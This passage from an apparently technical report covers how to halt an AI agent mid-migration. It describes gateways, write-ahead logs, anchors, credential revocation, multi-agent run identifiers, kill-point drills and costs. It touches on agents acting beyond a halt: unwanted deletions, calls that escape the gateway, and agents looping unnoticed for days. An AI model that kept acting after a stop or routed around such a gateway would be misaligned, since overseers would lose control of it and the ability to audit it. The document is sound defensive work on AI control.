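The log accounts for all 20 calls. Ten succeeded, eight never left the gateway, the copy had no effect, and the email is unresolved.

The controller looks up identifiers through its own read-only account because it has disabled the agent's. It treats an identifier as missing only after confirming that the new database has no unfinished transactions. Customer 4812 is again in neither database, and the responders can restore the customer's record from the protected store.

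Waiting another half second before ending the sessions might have let the copy finish, but it could equally have let another deletion finish. A company can allow such a grace period if it knows its calls are harmless to complete, but during an emergency it usually doesn't know that.

The controller cannot recall the email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that only the service carrying out the request can prevent the effect.

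The controller should report this uncertainty. Zhu and Wang allow three answers to the question of whether an agent's authority has ended: yes, no, and indeterminate. A missed time limit never turns "indeterminate" into "yes". At 14:03:49 the controller can report that the agent's access to both databases has ended and that its last request to the mail company is indeterminate.

### When the recorder or the log store fails

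In a second run, the recorder crashes at 14:03:06.5, half a second before the operator presses stop. The recorder can no longer confirm dispatch entries, so the gateway sends nothing more. Replies to the three database calls in flight arrive within 0.3 seconds. The gateway writes their outcomes to a *reserve file*, a small file on its own disk for this purpose, and the later entries about the halt go there too.

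In a third run, the recorder works but has been unable to reach the log store since 14:02:07.

| | Everything works | Recorder down | Store unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last call sent | By 14:03:07.1 | By 14:03:06.5 | By 14:03:07.1 |
| Calls never sent | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Entries for the batch and the halt | 65, in the recorder and the store | 31 in the recorder, 25 in the reserve file | 65, on the recorder's disk only |
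| Outcomes unknown at the closing entry | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The run that loses the recorder has fewer unknown outcomes than the normal run because the gateway stopped sending calls earlier, before it reached the email. But this also lets anyone who can crash the recorder stop the migration. The reserve file starts a separate chain, so its first entry should contain the hash and count from the last anchor. The controller then anchors the reserve file.

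A frozen recorder is harder to handle than a crashed one because its network connection stays open but it doesn't answer, so a gateway without a time limit would keep waiting. The gateway should refuse the call after perhaps half a second. The recorder may recover and save the dispatch entry later, so the gateway must follow up with an outcome of "not sent".

Shaw tested freezes as well as crashes, network cuts, slow databases and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the log. But 4,548 answers came after the client's two-second limit, by which time a real client would have stopped waiting. Late entries are common enough during failures that investigators should expect them.

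When the store is unreachable, the recorder's disk holds the only copy of 1,800 entries by the time of the stop, and the halt adds another 24. The anchors still go out by another route, but they can't restore lost entries. The controller must leave the recorder's machine alone until the upload finishes, even if the closing entry and final anchor are in place.

The company also has to decide how long the agent may run like this before anyone stops it. In five minutes, 9,000 entries would accumulate on one disk. After that, the gateway could refuse deletions but still permit address lookups.

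### Records that span several agents

A second agent in the migration corrects addresses in the new database. Complete logs from both agents are of limited use if nobody can tell which of the second agent's actions the first agent caused.

Researchers, companies and officials discussed this at the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore organised in May 2026. Under their guidance on auditability, developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and companies deploying agents should protect those logs and use them in incident response. When several agents work together, keeping the audit trails coherent is the responsibility of whoever operates the *orchestration layer*, the software that assigns them work.

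In the migration, the company's orchestration software should give the whole job one run identifier, and each delegated task the identifier of the request that created it. The gateway checks both before it accepts a call. When the operator stops the first agent, the controller can search the log for everything that agent delegated, and investigators can trace a wrong address to the instruction that produced it. If a contractor ran the second agent, the contract should specify whose software assigns the identifiers and who keeps the combined log.

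These identifiers also keep a stop from spreading too far. The second agent may be correcting other addresses at the customer service team's request. Zhu and Wang point out that shutting down a shared worker would end valid work, but leaving it alone could let it keep acting on authority that no longer exists. They propose letting it continue only under a permission that doesn't depend on the halted agent. The controller would withdraw the token that came from the migration agent and leave the one from customer service.

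One recommendation from the exchange is that cloud platforms clear each session's state and memory when the session ends. This protects the next user but conflicts with preserving evidence, because it erases the working context. The controller avoids the conflict by copying memory in state 5, before the session ends in state 8. The exchange left the retirement of agents, including how to preserve audit evidence, to future work.

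### Drills

A company can test all this by halting a copy of the pipeline that runs on copies of the databases and a simulated mail service. Halting it at random moments shows what a real stop would typically lose, so most drills should use random timing.

However, random halts seldom hit the most dangerous gaps. Suppose one millisecond passes between saving a dispatch entry and sending the request. At ten calls a second, that gap is open 1% of the time, and 100 random halts would hit it about once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends killing the program at named points instead of after a set number of seconds. It also requires checking the program's exit status, because a kill that missed its target can look like a successful recovery.

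For the migration, engineers could kill the gateway at five points during a deletion:

| Gateway killed | Last entry in the log | Customer in the old database |
|---|---|---|
| After the intent entry | Intent | Still there |
| After the dispatch entry, before sending | Dispatch | Still there |
| After the database acts, before the reply | Dispatch | Deleted |
| After the reply, before the outcome entry | Dispatch | Deleted |
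| After the outcome entry | Outcome | Deleted |

Three of the five cases end with the same log entry, and responders can tell whether the deletion happened only from the identifier in the database. The drill should confirm that they reach the right answer in each case.

Joshi also stops the agent at moments that depend on what it is doing, such as while the model is still replying, while an approval request is open, or during the wait before a retry. Joshi repeats the tests that involve a race between two events thirty times, but that can still miss a fault. If a stop failed one time in ten, there would be about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that all 30 drills succeeded. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with similar confidence takes about 300 drills. Such rare faults do occur, since one of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found the cause.

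After each drill, the engineers shut everything down so that no late entry can arrive, as Shaw did before reading the log. They then compare the log store, the gateway's own list of calls and the databases' logs, matching entries by identifier.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lost entries | Entries that the recorder confirmed but that are missing from the store once uploads have finished | 0 |
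| Unexplained actions | Changes made with the agent's credentials that have no dispatch entry | 0 |
| Time to stop | Time of the last change at any service minus time of the stop order | Under 1 second for the databases |
| Unknown outcomes | Dispatched calls that nobody can settle within an hour | No more than the calls in flight |

Time to stop should be measured from the halt order to the agent's last change in the outside world, because a harness can report that it has stopped while its tools are still running. In the migration, the last change came at most 0.3 seconds after the halt order, although the processes ran for another 42 seconds. The database's clock may differ from the controller's, so engineers should also check the sequence of events within each database's log. Any change by the agent that is logged after the entry disabling its account is a failure, regardless of the timestamps.

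A single unexplained action is more serious than a dozen lost entries, because it means the agent has a route around the gateway that a real halt would not have closed. Lost entries usually result from a slow disk or a broken upload.

The comparison needs its own test, because a script that never finds a fault may be broken. Shaw deliberately weakened the database's settings to confirm that the checker detected the lost decisions. The engineers can test their script in a similar way by removing one entry from a copy of the log and making one deletion in the test database by hand. The script should report both.

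Xu notes that tests that kill processes and inject disk errors don't show what a power cut would do, so a few drills should cut the power to a test machine. Drills are worth repeating after every update to the harness, because *Stop Means Stop* found that a stop could work for one kind of tool and fail for another in the same framework.

These exercises are likely to find faults. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, which met 11 items and failed 14, including the one on stopping. Joshi did not test the other five.

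### Costs

The design adds about 12 milliseconds to each call, 10 for the two forced entries and about 2 for messages between the gateway and the recorder. In *Stop Means Stop*, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write without durable storage. With durable storage, it approved 124 actions a second for one client and about 12,000 for 128 clients, because many actions shared each flush. One gateway could therefore serve far more agents than most companies run.

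Storage is cheap. Thirty entries a second at 500 bytes each come to 1.3 gigabytes a day, or about 470 gigabytes for a year of continuous work. At 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping that year's log costs about $12 a month. Each halt adds an 8-gigabyte copy of memory and a disk snapshot to the stored data.

Downtime is a bigger drawback, since the agent stops if the gateway or recorder breaks. A company can reduce this risk by running spare copies of the gateway. *Stop Means Stop* reports a test in which the leader of a three-copy cluster was killed. A new leader was in place within 1.9 seconds and still refused to repeat an action that the old one had approved. Keeping the copies in different places slows every call. With a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between them, the median approval took 21.5 milliseconds.

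Most of the work is setup. The code connecting Python tools to the gate was only 22 lines long, but engineers still have to find every tool that can change something and route it through the gateway.

### A smaller version for a small team

A team of two or three people can build a smaller version with one extra machine and a second cloud account. The extra machine holds the passwords, runs the gateway and writes the log. Every ten seconds it copies new entries to write-once storage in the second account, and every minute it emails the latest hash and entry count to a mailbox at another provider. To stop the agent, someone closes the gateway from a phone and then pauses the agent's virtual machine in the cloud provider's console.

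This version loses more when something breaks. If the extra machine is destroyed, up to 300 entries are lost, and an intruder who takes it over can alter up to 1,800 entries that no anchor covers yet. The same person can also stop and restart the agent. But a forced kill of the harness leaves the log complete, and the agent still has no passwords to use elsewhere.

Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested simple controls suited to a team of this size, using simulated costs. The first is a stop flag that the agent checks before each action but cannot change. The example code uses an environment variable for this flag, a setting that a program receives when it starts. This would not work in practice because an outsider can't normally change the variable while the program runs, and the program can change its own copy. The code also lets the agent run if the flag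 is missing. For real use, Hemingway recommends keeping the flag in an outside store and stopping the agent when the control fails, and a gateway that starts closed does both.

The second control is a cap on the number of steps, which matters for a team with nobody watching at night. Hemingway retells an account of a four-agent system in which two of the agents sent each other messages in a loop for eleven days while every health check passed. The team noticed when the bill reached $47,000. The test agent's loop makes five calls a second, so a cap of 50 steps would end it in ten seconds.

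The migration needs a higher cap. With a cap of 2,000 calls, the gateway would close every 200 seconds and reopen only after a script confirmed that every customer was still in at least one database. This check would have caught the early deletions even if nobody was there to press stop.
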